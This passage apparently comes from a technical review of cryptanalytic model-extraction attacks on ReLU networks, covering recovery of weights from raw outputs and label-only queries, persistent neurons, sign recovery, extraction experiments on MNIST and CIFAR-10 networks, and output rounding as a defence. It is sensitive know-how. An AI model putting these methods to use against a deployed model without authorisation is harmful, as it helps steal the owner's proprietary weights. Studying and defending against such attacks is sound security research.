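Some weights have no effect anywhere in such a region, so a copy works just as well without them. Liu and colleagues call a weight effective if the two neurons it connects are both active for at least one input in the region.

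The small 2-3-2-1 network shows how much this depends on the region. On the square where both inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, the second and third first-layer neurons are never active. The second neuron of the second layer then equals $-3h_1-3$, so it is never active either. The network computes $\sigma(2h_1-2)+3$ on this square, and the only effective weight among the six in the second layer is the 2 that connects the first neuron of each layer. An attacker confined to the square could set the other five weights to zero and still match the network there.

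Neurons that are always active are harder to dismiss. They act as a fixed linear map, which Liu and colleagues expect the attack to absorb when it recovers the output layer, but this may not always happen. For $x$ between $-5$ and $5$, $\sigma(x+10)+\sigma(x)$ equals $x+10+\sigma(x)$. The first neuron never switches, so the attacker finds only the second, and no output weight on $\sigma(x)$ can produce the missing $x+10$. The copy needs an extra linear term that bypasses the layer.

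### With correct earlier layers

In the layer-by-layer test, the attack recovered most effective weights at every depth. The times and queries below are for recovering signatures, with 3,000 critical points used for each layer after the first.

| Network | Effective weights recovered | Time | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3072-8$^{(8)}$-10 | 99.91% | 27 h 38 min | about 880 million |
| 784-8$^{(8)}$-1 | 99.71% | 2 h 6 min | about 210 million |
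| 784-16$^{(8)}$-1 | 99.82% | 11 h 17 min | about 370 million |

The network with 16 neurons per layer allows the most direct comparison with earlier work, because Foerster and her co-authors attacked the same architecture. They spent 36 hours on the fourth layer and found only 6 of its 16 neurons. Liu and colleagues recovered 99.61 percent of the fourth layer's effective weights in 40 minutes. In the eighth layer, where the older attack found nothing, they recovered 93.78 percent in just under four hours. They report at least 93 percent for every layer beyond the third. The older figures count all weights, not just effective ones, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

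This is strong evidence that rank deficiency and noise components had stopped the older attack, and that the remedies largely overcome them at this width and depth. It doesn't show that an attacker could have reached the eighth layer unaided.

### Why 99.7 percent of the weights says little

The overall percentages are so high mainly because the first layer is so large. The 784-8$^{(8)}$-1 network has 6,728 weights, of which $784\times8=6{,}272$ belong to the first layer and 456 to the remaining layers. 104 of the weights had no measured effect in the box, which leaves 6,624 effective ones. A copy with only the first layer correct would therefore have 94.7 percent of the effective weights.

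The attack missed 19 effective weights in this network. If all the ineffective weights lie after the first layer, the attack recovered 333 of the 352 effective weights in the later layers, or 94.6 percent. The same calculation gives 94.7 percent for the CIFAR-10 network and 98.5 percent for the wider MNIST network.

Some weights matter for far more inputs than others, so even these figures don't measure how well the copy works. Liu and colleagues also measure coverage, the share of the input region on which no unrecovered weight is effective. They estimate it by sending many random inputs through the network and checking which ones activate both neurons connected by a missing weight. In the layer-by-layer test, coverage was 91.75 percent for the CIFAR-10 network, 74.12 percent for the narrow MNIST network and 71.35 percent for the wider one. The wider network had the lowest coverage, although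 the attack recovered a larger share of later weights from it than from either of the others.

Coverage doesn't depend on how precisely the attacker has recovered the other weights, so it separates missing information from numerical error. It can be slightly pessimistic because an input counts as uncovered if both neurons are active, even when inactive neurons in later layers keep the effect from reaching the output.

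Coverage also depends on the choice of inputs. Digit images, with pixel values between 0 and 1 or 0 and 255, occupy a tiny part of the box, so a copy with 74 percent coverage could be correct on a larger or smaller share of real images.

### With only the attacker's own results

The end-to-end attack got through all the layers of both networks with eight neurons per layer. Coverage was 73.47 percent for the CIFAR-10 network and 74.82 percent for the MNIST network. On roughly those shares of the box, the copies' outputs had relative errors of at most $3.64\times10^{-4}$ and $2.96\times10^{-5}$, respectively, so they were correct to three to five digits. The maximum error rose sharply when Liu and colleagues required the bound to hold on a larger share of inputs, because that share included inputs whose outputs depend on missing weights.

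Recovering both the signatures and the signs took about 19.5 hours and 930 million queries for the CIFAR-10 network, roughly eleven times as long and three times as many queries as for the MNIST network.

The table gives the coverage of each hidden layer in these attacks.

| Layer | 3072-8$^{(8)}$-10 | 784-8$^{(8)}$-1 | 784-16$^{(8)}$-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
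| 3 | 98.97% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 75.11% | 100% | 98.78% |
| 5 | 98.43% | 93.75% | 88.28% |
| 6 | 95.06% | 93.75% | 87.69% |
| 7 | 97.12% | 76.21% | 28.09% |
| 8 | 99.06% | 88.50% | not reached |

In both completed attacks, coverage of the whole network is only slightly below that of its worst layer, so missing weights in different layers largely affect the same inputs.

A single missing weight can account for much of the lost coverage. In the fourth layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the attack missed a weight whose two neurons are both active on 23 percent of the box, which leaves those inputs uncovered. The weight belongs to a neuron that rarely switches because it is active 98 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues expect that more queries or a slightly smaller box would help. In the seventh layer of the MNIST network, one missing weight affects 11 percent of the box.

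The CIFAR-10 network also shows that the number of weights recovered is a poor guide to coverage. With correct earlier layers, the attack recovered 99.91 percent of the effective weights, missing 23, and coverage was 91.75 percent. End to end, it recovered 99.90 percent, which implies about 25 missed weights, but coverage fell to 73.47 percent.

For the narrow MNIST network, the end-to-end attack missed about 21 effective weights, compared with 19 in the layer-by-layer test, and its coverage was slightly higher. Inherited errors therefore caused the attack to miss almost no additional weights in either narrow network, although they made the outputs less accurate.

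Inherited errors hurt recovery far more in the network with 16 neurons per layer. In the seventh layer, the attack found only 12 of the 16 signatures, at low precision, and could recover neither the signs nor the next layer. With correct earlier layers, the same method had recovered at least 93 percent of the effective weights in layers seven and eight. Numerical error may be only part of the cause. The attack also missed 8 to 10 percent of the effective weights in each of layers five and six, which makes some of the coefficients for layer seven wrong.

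According to their paper's abstract, the attack extracts "consistently at least eight layers" of networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. In the layer-by-layer test, this holds for all three networks if recovering most of the effective weights counts as extraction. In the end-to-end attack, it holds only for the two networks with eight neurons per layer, and about a quarter of the box remains uncovered in each. No completed attack went beyond eight hidden layers, so the experiments don't support "at least" either.

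### What stays missing

Liu and colleagues sort the unrecovered weights by when the two connected neurons are active. Take a weight from neuron $k$ in one layer to neuron $j$ in the next:

- If $j$ and $k$ are never active together, the weight is non-effective and the copy doesn't need it.
- If they are sometimes active together, but $j$ is also inactive at some inputs where $k$ is active, the weight is query-intensive. The attacker could find it with enough critical points.
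- If $j$ is active whenever $k$ is, and $k$ is sometimes active, the weight is unreachable. Neuron $j$ never switches while $k$ is active, so the weight has no effect at any of $j$'s critical points.

The counts below come from the layer-by-layer test.

| Network | Critical points per layer | Non-effective | Query-intensive | Unreachable | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3072-8$^{(8)}$-10 | 3,000 | 98 | 18 | 5 | 91.75% |
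| 784-8$^{(8)}$-1 | 3,000 | 104 | 11 | 8 | 74.12% |
| 784-8$^{(8)}$-1 | 6,000 | 102 | 5 | 8 | 74.78% |
| 784-16$^{(8)}$-1 | 3,000 | 130 | 25 | 0 | 71.35% |
| 784-16$^{(8)}$-1 | 6,000 | 96 | 7 | 0 | 79.53% |

Doubling the number of critical points more than halved the query-intensive weights in both MNIST networks. It raised coverage by eight percentage points in the wider network but by less than one in the narrow network, where the eight unreachable weights remained. The CIFAR-10 attack ran out of memory at 6,000 critical points. Liu and colleagues put the gain at 0.9 percent of the weights for both networks, but by their counts it is only about 0.1 percent, or 6 more effective weights in one network and 18 in the other.

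The number of non-effective weights also fell, from 130 to 96 in the wider network. This should be impossible, because to recover a weight the attacker needs a critical point of $j$ at which $k$ is active, and both neurons are active just to one side of that point. At least 34 of the weights counted as non-effective were therefore probably effective on regions too small for the random test inputs to hit. These weights hardly affect coverage, but they show that the count of effective weights is an estimate.

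Some weights labelled "query-intensive" may be unrecoverable even with more queries. In deeper layers, the inputs that activate $k$ can form several separate regions. If $j$ is always active in some of these regions and always inactive in the rest, it never switches while $k$ is active, so more critical points won't reveal the weight.

"Unreachable" applies only to this method of attack, because the network's outputs can still reveal the weight. Consider a network with one input, where

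$$h_1=\sigma(x+1),\qquad h_2=\sigma(x-1),\qquad f=\sigma(h_1+3h_2-1).$$

The second-layer neuron switches only at $x=0$, where $h_2$ is inactive, so its critical point gives no information about the weight 3. But at $x=1$, where $h_2$ switches on, the slope of $f$ rises from 1 to 4. An attacker who already knows the rest of the network can calculate the missing weight from this change. This is difficult in a deep network because the attacker needs the weight while the later layers are still unknown.

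### When the function doesn't determine the weights

No query in the region can reveal non-effective weights. Changing these weights is one example of a hidden symmetry, a change to the parameters that leaves the function the same but is neither a reordering of neurons nor a positive rescaling.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four ways hidden symmetries arise. A neuron may never be active, so small changes to its weights have no effect. Two neurons in neighbouring layers may never be active together, so the weight between them has no effect. A later ReLU may output zero wherever certain earlier parameters would make a difference. Or all of a layer's outputs may lie in a lower-dimensional flat subspace, so many different weight rows in the next layer give the same values.

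Weights can be non-effective or unreachable when the surfaces formed by the critical points of two neurons, $j$ and $k$, don't cross. If all of $j$'s critical points lie on the inactive side of $k$, none of them gives information about the weight between $j$ and $k$. Conversely, Grigsby and colleagues cite a result by Rolnick and Körding that rules out hidden symmetries if every pair of surfaces from neighbouring layers crosses and some technical conditions hold.

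Grillo and Montúfar proved that a network's function can determine its weights, but not how often it does. Grigsby and colleagues note that every architecture with at least one hidden layer also has a positive share of parameter settings with hidden symmetries.

To estimate how common they are, Grigsby and colleagues measured the functional dimension of random networks, the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the function. They computed the gradient of the output with respect to all parameters at many random inputs and took the rank of the resulting matrix. Grillo and Montúfar later proved that the highest possible value is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, as long as the input and all hidden layers have width at least two. A lower value means the function leaves some parameters undetermined.

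With three hidden layers, 25 percent of the networks of width 5, 48 percent of those of width 10 and 66 percent of those of width 15 reached the maximum. With five hidden layers, only 1, 3 and 5 percent did. Each figure comes from 5,000 untrained networks with as many inputs as neurons per layer. The true shares may be higher, because random inputs can miss small regions where a parameter matters.

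Widening the hidden layers helped only when the number of inputs also grew. When the number of inputs stayed at 5, the share of networks at the maximum fell slightly as the hidden layers became wider. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that two neurons' surfaces are more likely to cross in a higher-dimensional input space. The 784 pixels of an MNIST image offer limited help in a network with eight neurons per layer, because every layer after the first receives only eight numbers.

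The attacks fit this picture, although three trained networks are too few to test it. None of the networks reached the maximum dimension on the box. For 784-8$^{(8)}$-1, which has 6,793 parameters including biases, that maximum is 6,729, and its 104 non-effective weights would reduce the dimension to at most 6,625. These make up about 23 percent of its weights after the first layer, compared with only 7 percent in the network of width 16, which also had no unreachable weights.

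### Can training fill the gaps?

In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) try to complete a partly recovered network using distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model on the original's answers. They start from the extracted weight rows, estimate the biases, fit an output layer to the original's predicted labels and search for signs that improve agreement. They then train the missing rows while blocking updates to the recovered ones. The optimizer's weight decay still shrank the recovered rows by up to about $10^{-4}$ per entry, so they also tested a version that restores these rows after every step.

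Their extraction stage was not a realistic attack, as they point out. The code read gradients, hidden activations and the true weights of earlier layers. The results therefore show what training can do with a partial extraction, but not what an outsider could achieve.

One target network had four hidden layers of 64 neurons and classified artificial clusters of points. Extraction recovered 139 of the 256 weight rows, none of them in the last hidden layer. The completed copy agreed with the original on every test input, even though only about half of the recovered rows had the right sign, no better than chance. Distillation without any recovered rows also reached 100 percent, so the task was too easy to show whether the recovered rows helped. On random inputs unlike the training data, the completed copy agreed with the original 43 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for distillation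 alone.

For a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons, extraction recovered 499 of the 832 rows, and the completed copy agreed with the original on 56.4 percent of images, compared with 50.3 percent for distillation. For a variant with the leaky ReLU, which passes a small fraction of each negative value, extraction recovered 807 rows, but agreement rose only to 58.3 percent. The recovered rows seem to help, but the comparison favours extraction because distillation had no access to the network's internals.

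Training can therefore turn a partial extraction into a complete classifier, but the classifier's agreement with the original network doesn't show that the trained rows match the original ones. An attacker who needs correct weights to continue to the next layer can't rely on the trained rows.

Raw outputs would constrain the missing weights much more tightly than labels do. As long as the activation pattern stays the same, the output is an affine function of any single weight. If only one weight were missing, a single query at an input where that weight affects the output could determine it. When weights are missing from several layers, the equations contain their products, and a wrong guess can also change which neurons are active. Biswas and colleagues trained only on labels, so their experiments don't test recovery from raw outputs.

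## Do the same obstacles appear with label-only answers and other kinds of network?

An attacker who sees only labels can also compute weights directly, without training a copy. In this hard-label setting, the attacker can't observe kinks in the outputs but can locate the decision boundary, where the two highest outputs are equal and the label changes. The outputs are affine between kinks, so this boundary consists of flat pieces, and it generally bends where it crosses a neuron's critical points. An input on such a bend is an intersection point, a critical point that lies on the decision boundary.

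Suppose the small 2-3-2-1 network returns only whether its output is above $-2$. The point $(10,3)$ is an intersection point because the output there is exactly $-2$ and the first neuron of the second layer is at zero. The output has slope $(-3.5,-3)$ on the side where the neuron is inactive and $(-6,1)$ on the other. The difference, $(-2.5,4)$, is the neuron's row multiplied by the local linear map, and an attacker with raw outputs can measure it. With labels alone, the attacker can find only the direction each flat piece of the decision boundary faces. This determines each slope only up to a positive factor, so the difference could point in many directions.

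In networks with more inputs, the attacker gets equations from the directions $n$ that are perpendicular to both slopes. A small step along $n$ stays on the bend, so the neuron stays at zero:

$$\big(\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}n\big)\cdot w=0.$$

With $d_0$ inputs, each intersection point has $d_0-2$ independent directions of this kind. Even when the local linear map has full rank, these directions only narrow the row $w$ to a plane. A second intersection point for the same neuron gives another plane, and the true row lies where the two planes meet.

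All three obstacles carry over to label-only answers, because the equations still contain $\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}$. An early layer with few active neurons limits the equations' rank, later neurons also bend the decision boundary, and errors in the recovered layers distort the coefficients. Each measurement also takes more queries. To find the orientation of a flat piece of the boundary, the attacker steps off it and searches along each input axis for the distance back, which takes hundreds of searches per piece for an MNIST classifier.

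Yi Chen and colleagues presented the first label-only attack at Asiacrypt 2024. It needed exponential time and, according to Ito and colleagues, worked only on limited models. At Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues claimed polynomial time for their attack, which recovered a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers. Their experiment took shortcuts, such as reading slopes from the model instead of measuring them.

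They later added a demonstration that uses only labels, on an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* cautions that the network's hidden-layer weights are orthogonal and that its designers set the biases so that each neuron is active about half the time. Such a network is unusually easy to attack because its weight matrices don't magnify errors and it isn't hard to find inputs where each neuron switches between active and inactive.

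### Neurons that hardly ever switch

The polynomial-time claim depends on finding intersection points for every neuron with a polynomial number of queries. In October 2025, Ito and colleagues argued that this becomes unrealistic as networks get deeper. They call a neuron persistent if it is active on all but a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and dead if it is inactive on all but a share that small. If $\varepsilon$ is well below $1/N$, an attacker who tries $N$ random inputs will probably never see such a neuron switch.

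A copy of the network can leave out dead neurons with little harm. A persistent neuron sends a signal to the next layer at nearly every input, but the attacker has no equations for its weights without critical points.

To see how common such neurons are, Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer, five on MNIST and five on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. In each layer they looked for the neuron least often active and the one least often inactive. Both of these minimum probabilities fell roughly exponentially with depth. They also collected a million intersection points and counted how many belonged to each neuron. In the tenth layer, a neuron with probability $p$ of being active had a share proportional to $2p(1-p)$, the chance that its state differs between two random inputs. That chance is about two in a million for a neuron that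 is inactive at one input in a million.

The experiments are good evidence that random search takes exponential time in these networks. They don't prove that every attack must, because an attacker might have a more directed way to find inputs where a particular neuron switches. Even a directed search will fail if the neuron never switches. How often this happens depends on the network. Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported no persistent neurons in their CIFAR-10 network.

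### Why more points don't remove the error

Suppose the attacker has missed one persistent neuron in layer $i-1$ and now attacks a neuron in layer $i$. Let $w_k$ be that neuron's weight on the missing one and $w'$ the rest of its row. For a direction along the bend, let $a$ be the vector of changes in the known neurons' outputs and $t$ the change in the missing neuron's output. The correct equation is

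$$w'\cdot a+w_k\,t=0,$$

but the attacker, who treats the missing neuron as dead, tries to solve $w'\cdot a=0$. With many directions this usually has no exact solution, so the attacker takes the unit vector that makes the average of $(w'\cdot a)^2$ as small as possible.

Write $G$ for the average of $aa^{\top}$, $\beta$ for the average of $ta$ and $\alpha$ for the average of $t^2$. Multiplying the correct equation by $a$ or by $t$ and averaging gives

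$$Gw'+w_k\beta=0,\qquad \beta\cdot w'+w_k\alpha=0.$$

Eliminating $w_k$ leaves

$$\Big(G-\frac{\beta\beta^{\top}}{\alpha}\Big)w'=0.$$

The attacker can't compute $\alpha$ or $\beta$ without knowing $t$, so they use $G$ alone. More intersection points improve the estimate of $G$, but the error remains because $G$ is the wrong matrix. The second equation shows that the error disappears if $w_k=0$, because the neuron then doesn't use the missing one.

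Ito and colleagues tested this by withholding one persistent neuron in the ninth layer and recovering the neurons of the tenth. They collected ten million intersection points per network, kept the tenth-layer neurons with at least 50 points, and used 50 points for each. They measured error as $1-\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the recovered row and the true one. The error fell as they used more points, then levelled off. They also derived a theoretical bound on the angle, which followed the measurements closely.

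More precise arithmetic wouldn't lower that error floor. The analysis already assumes exact intersection points and a correct grouping of points by neuron, so the remaining error comes entirely from the missing neuron. In a real attack, numerical error would add to it, and the missing neuron could also cause points to be grouped incorrectly.

The floor was lower in wider networks. Across widths from 16 to 256, the error fell in proportion to about $d^{-1.12}$ on MNIST and $d^{-1.51}$ on Fashion-MNIST, where $d$ is the width. These fits imply that the error at width 256 is smaller than at width 16 by a factor of about 22 on MNIST and 66 on Fashion-MNIST. Ito and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which $w'$ points in a random direction. A random unit vector in $d$ dimensions has a component of only about $1/\sqrt d$ along the fixed direction $\beta$, and $1-\cos\theta$ grows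 with the square of that component. However, an attacker can't choose the target's width, and a small error in the tenth layer still enters the coefficients for the eleventh.

### Reading a persistent neuron from the next layer

Ito and colleagues' remedy, cross-layer extraction, uses the fact that a neuron which never switches behaves like a linear function. Take a network with inputs between $-5$ and $5$ and two first-layer neurons, $p=\sigma(x_1+x_2+10)$ and $h=\sigma(x_1)$. The first is active at every interior input, so the attacker finds only $h$. Now let a second-layer neuron have the value $2p-3h-25$ before its ReLU. At its critical points,

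$$2x_1+2x_2-3h-5=0.$$

An attacker who looks for the coefficients of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $h$ together finds $(2,2,-3)$ up to a constant factor. The first two entries are a multiple of $(1,1)$, the weights of the hidden neuron. The bias of $p$ has merged with that of the second-layer neuron, but the attacker doesn't have to separate them to build the copy, which only requires a first-layer neuron without a ReLU.

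The enlarged system can also be rank deficient. Where $h$ is active, it equals $x_1$, so adding $(1,0,-1)$ to the coefficients changes nothing. Where $h$ is inactive, its coefficient has no effect. The attacker therefore needs points where $h$ is active and points where it is inactive. In general, the outputs of layer $i$ are locally affine functions of those of layer $i-1$, so a system that contains both is rank deficient at any one point. Comparing two points at a time often isn't enough to tell whether they belong together. In tests on MNIST networks, three points separated true groups from false ones at widths 128 and 256, and four points did at width 64. Starting from triples takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points.

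When a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker can recover only one weighted sum of their rows from each neuron in the next layer. The attacker collects as many independent sums as there are persistent neurons and uses these sums as the rows. Ito and colleagues tried this on the fourth layers of three networks, which had 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons. In each case, the number of independent sums matched the number of persistent neurons, and the recovered rows spanned the right space to within an angle of about $10^{-8}$.

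The copy is correct only where the persistent neurons are active and the dead ones are inactive. With $n$ persistent and $m$ dead neurons, this holds for at least a share $1-(n+m)\varepsilon$ of inputs, which is 99.99 percent for 100 such neurons with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. Ito and colleagues expect the same difficulty when queries return raw outputs, because kinks don't reveal a persistent neuron's weights in that setting either. They leave adapting the remedy to raw outputs as an open problem.

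### Finding signs without walking along the boundary

The Eurocrypt attack found a neuron's sign by moving along the decision boundary in both directions from an intersection point. The side on which a later neuron switched sooner was more likely to be the active one, so each point could provide a vote on the sign. In *Normal Alignment*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how this method degrades with depth in a CIFAR-10 network with four hidden layers. In the first hidden layer, 99.7 percent of the attempted points produced a vote, but in the fourth only 3.2 percent did. The votes were right between 53 and 57 percent of the time, little better than chance.

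Two methods from 2026 instead use the slopes that the attacker has already measured. At $(10,3)$ in the small network, the recovered row corresponds to the direction $(-2.5,4)$ in the input space. The cosine of the angle between this direction and the slope is $0.66$ on the active side and $-0.15$ on the inactive side. The cosine tends to be larger in magnitude on the active side because the slope there includes the neuron's own contribution. Other neurons can make the comparison misleading at any one point, so the attacker combines comparisons from many points.

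In deep layers, the local linear map stretches some directions far more than others, which makes the difference hard to detect. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* corrects for this stretching and gives less weight to directions that many neurons in the layer share. The paper estimates that about 45 points per neuron are enough. Given correct signatures and correct earlier layers, the method used 50 points per neuron to find 506 of 510 signs in layers 2 to 5 of an MNIST network of width 128. Boundary walking found 337 from the same points, though its inventors recommend about 1,000 points per neuron for these layers.

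Normal Alignment relies on the same asymmetry. On a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons, its votes were right about 70 percent of the time in deep layers, while boundary walking's votes were right about 53 percent of the time in layers 3 to 7. If votes are independent, a standard bound shows that 58 votes at 70 percent accuracy are enough for a 99 percent chance of a correct majority. At 53 percent accuracy, the same bound requires about 2,600 votes.

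Tang and colleagues then combined the votes with a system of equations, much as Liu and colleagues had done for raw outputs. This found all 512 signs in the CIFAR-10 network and all 320 in an MNIST network with four hidden layers. The same equations with boundary walking found 469 and 296, even with five times as many points per neuron. To correct the remaining mistakes by trial, an attacker would have to test up to $2^{52}$ and $2^{82}$ combinations.

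Tang and colleagues describe their result as exact sign recovery in polynomial time. Their experiments support this for two networks whose signatures and earlier layers the attacker already had. For the CIFAR-10 network, they also computed the slopes from the model's parameters and estimated how many queries it would have taken to measure them.

### Faster grouping with the same rank problem

Attacking a deep layer takes many points because some neurons rarely switch, and the attacker must also work out which points belong to the same neuron. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, made this grouping much faster. They translate the two slopes at each intersection point into the input space of the target layer, where the two resulting vectors span a plane that contains the neuron's weight row. Two points of the same neuron give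 planes that both contain this row, so their four vectors have rank below 4, while points of different neurons normally give rank 4.

For a layer with $d$ inputs, the older test computed the rank of about $2d$ vectors for every pair of points. A variant of the new method estimates the neuron's direction at each point and compares the estimates. It grouped 2,000 points in about a minute, while the older test took around 847 hours.

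Translating the slopes into the layer's input space requires solving a system with $\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}$, so rank deficiency is a problem here too. When the solution isn't unique, Chen and colleagues take the shortest one, which they argue is a good approximation if only a few directions are missing and the lost part of the vector is small. At the low ranks that Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured in deep layers, dozens of directions can be missing, so the approximation could be poor. The new method makes large collections of points manageable but doesn't provide the missing equations.

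Chen and colleagues tested their method on an MNIST network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Using only labels, they recovered the signatures of all the neurons in the first two layers and 26 of the 64 in the third. They stopped there to keep the comparison with the older method practical, so the remaining 38 aren't failures. The largest weight error grew from about $5\times10^{-14}$ in the first layer to $4\times10^{-13}$ in the second and $1.4\times10^{-11}$ in the third. They did not attack the fourth layer, where the raw-output method had serious difficulty.

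### A complete attack on trained networks

In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo combined cross-layer extraction with their sign method in what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained deep ReLU networks. They encountered noise components, which formed more easily with labels. With raw outputs, the argument that later-layer points match assumes that every neuron in the target layer has the same state at both points. With labels, the argument still holds if one neuron differs, because its output appears in two equations, one for the later neuron's critical points and one for the decision boundary, and combining them correctly eliminates it. If each of eight neurons has a 90 percent chance of being in the same state at two points, all eight agree 43 percent of the time, but at least seven agree 81 percent of the time. The points must also involve the same pair of classes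 and match in the later layers.

Labels also produce a new kind of false signature. In deep layers, many intersection points can lie on one flat piece of the decision boundary, as seen from the target layer's input space. These points then satisfy a common equation, and the attacker recovers the direction of the decision boundary instead of a neuron's row. To catch this, the attacker translates each candidate back to the network's input space and compares it with the two slopes measured at each of its points. The attacker rejects the candidate if it is nearly parallel to one of the two slopes at more than 99 percent of the points.

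For noise components, the attack looks for new points where the candidate's surface meets the decision boundary and checks whether the boundary bends there. It also searches for points that reveal missing weights. If a weight can't be recovered from the neuron's own critical points, the attack recovers it from the next layer through cross-layer extraction.

The researchers attacked four networks with 784 inputs and 16 neurons in each hidden layer. They recovered every neuron except those that were inactive on at least 99 percent of Gaussian inputs, whose entries are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution.

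| Network | Hidden neurons recovered | Queries | Same label on Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 hidden layers | 64 of 64 | about 5 billion | 98.477% |
| MNIST, 6 hidden layers | 93 of 96 | about 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 hidden layers | 64 of 64 | about 5 billion | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 6 hidden layers | 95 of 96 | about 106 billion | 99.744% |

Collecting intersection points took almost all the queries, roughly 265,000 per point. Recovering the signatures afterwards took between 25 seconds and just over an hour per network, but these reported times exclude the collection. At a million queries per second, collecting the points for either six-layer network would take more than a day.

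The agreement figures come from 100,000 random inputs per network. These inputs look like static, so the figures don't show how often the copy and the original agree on real images of digits or clothes. A classifier may also assign most static to one or two classes. If it gave 95 percent of these inputs the same label, a copy that always answered with that label would reach 95 percent agreement. The researchers don't report how the labels were distributed. Agreement on labels also doesn't show whether the numerical outputs match, since multiplying all of them by the same positive number changes no label.

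The recovered weights are stronger evidence. After scaling to length 1, every recovered hidden-layer row was within $10^{-5}$ of the true one, so the 1.5 percent disagreement in the four-layer MNIST network is puzzling. The researchers suggest numerical errors and nearly dead neurons as possible causes. They had recovered every hidden neuron in this network, so numerical error is more likely, perhaps in the biases or the output layer, which the $10^{-5}$ figure doesn't cover.

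The attack found no persistent neurons in any of the four networks, so it remains unclear whether cross-layer extraction would allow a complete attack to succeed on the 20-layer networks where Ito and colleagues had found such neurons.

### Convolution, other activations and other shapes

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image. Many networks follow it with max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small window. Pooling adds a second source of bends, because the boundary can also bend where the largest value in a window changes place. An attacker who mistook such a bend for a neuron's critical point would set up the wrong equation. If $k$ is the kernel and $u$ and $v$ are the two image patches whose values tie, the correct one is

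$$k\cdot u+b=k\cdot v+b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k\cdot(u-v)=0.$$

The bias $b$ cancels, but the equation still constrains the kernel.

Sharing weights also eases the shortage of equations. Chen and colleagues attacked a max-pooling version of LeNet-5, a small convolutional classifier. Its second convolutional layer has 1,176 inputs, but each kernel has only 150 weights, and points from any position in the image can contribute equations for the same kernel. Using only labels, they recovered both convolutional layers in under 13 hours, with a largest weight error of about $10^{-11}$. They did not recover the fully connected layers that follow, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of depth.

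Networks that use PReLU or leaky ReLU are less prone to rank deficiency. If the slope for negative values isn't zero, the activation mask has full rank, so only narrow layers or too few inputs can limit the rank of the local linear map. This may help explain why Biswas and colleagues recovered far more rows from their leaky-ReLU network than from its ReLU counterpart. Small slopes can still make the equations ill-conditioned. With a slope of 0.01, a signal that passes through three inactive neurons shrinks by a factor of a million, so measurement errors matter far more. Noise components can still form in these networks.

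Smooth activations such as the sigmoid produce no kinks, so an attack that starts from critical points has nothing to find.

In an expansive network, the number of inputs can limit the rank even if every neuron is active. Ito and colleagues checked a tiny case with 4 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 3 outputs. With labels, each intersection point supplies at most two independent directions, too few to determine a row of ten weights, but the combined equations reached full rank once they had collected enough points. Combining equations requires knowing which points belong to the same neuron, and a pair of points supplies too few equations to determine whether they do.

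An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can't check the number of components against a layer's width. Shen and colleagues look for zeros in the next layer's weights, which should also reveal when a noise component has been accepted as a neuron, but only if the solution for those weights is unique. In a rank-deficient system, the solution with the smallest norm can give the false neuron nonzero weight and hide the mistake.

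## Do low precision, rounded outputs or special training protect a network?

The simplest way for a network's owner to try to make an attack harder is to round the outputs. At $(4,0)$ in the small 2-3-2-1 network, the output is 3, and a step of length $\epsilon$ to the left raises it to $3+2\epsilon$. If the network rounds to three decimal places and the attacker steps 0.0001 each way, the network returns 3.000 instead of 3.0002 on the left. All three outputs are then equal, so the second difference is zero and the attacker can't detect the kink. With a step of 0.1, the outputs are 3.2, 3 and 3, and rounding to three decimals can change the second difference by at most 1 percent.

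### Rounding the answers

Noman and colleagues tested output rounding as a defence in a 2026 student course project at MIT. The network still calculates in 64 bits but rounds its output to the nearest multiple of $s=2^{1-N}$, where $N$ is the number of bits. At $N=32$ the multiples are $2^{-31}$ apart, or about $5\times10^{-10}$. This rounding erases the output differences of about $10^{-11}$ that the original attack relies on.

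The students ran the 2020 code on three networks, 20-10-1, 40-20-1 and 10-15-15-1, each trained with three seeds. The code succeeded in eight of nine cases at $N=64$ and in none at $N=32$. The rounding changed the outputs by only about one part in $10^{10}$ on average, which is too small to matter to most users. That change is about a million times larger than the rounding noise of 64-bit arithmetic, although the students describe it as below that noise.

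Rounding the weights protects far less. The original attack still worked almost perfectly on networks with weights rounded to 16 bits. Such a network is still piecewise affine, so the attacker recovers the rounded weights.

### Longer steps defeat fine rounding

The students then designed an attack that takes the longest steps it can. To find the slope at $x$ in direction $d$, it queries the network at a distance $R$ on either side and calculates

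$$\frac{f_r(x+Rd)-f_r(x-Rd)}{2R},$$

where $f_r$ is the rounded output. Each answer is off by at most $s/2$, so the slope is off by at most $s/(2R)$. The attack lengthens $R$ until the two answers are at least 64 rounding steps apart, which limits the relative error to about 1.5 percent. If a query at the midpoint reveals a kink in between, it shortens $R$ again. Subtracting the slopes of two neighbouring flat pieces then gives a first-layer neuron's row of weights up to a factor.

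| Network | Hidden layers | Training seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-10-1 | 1 | 3 | All succeed at 18 bits or more, none at 16 or fewer |
| 40-20-1 | 1 | 3 | All succeed at 20 bits or more, two at 18, one at 16 |
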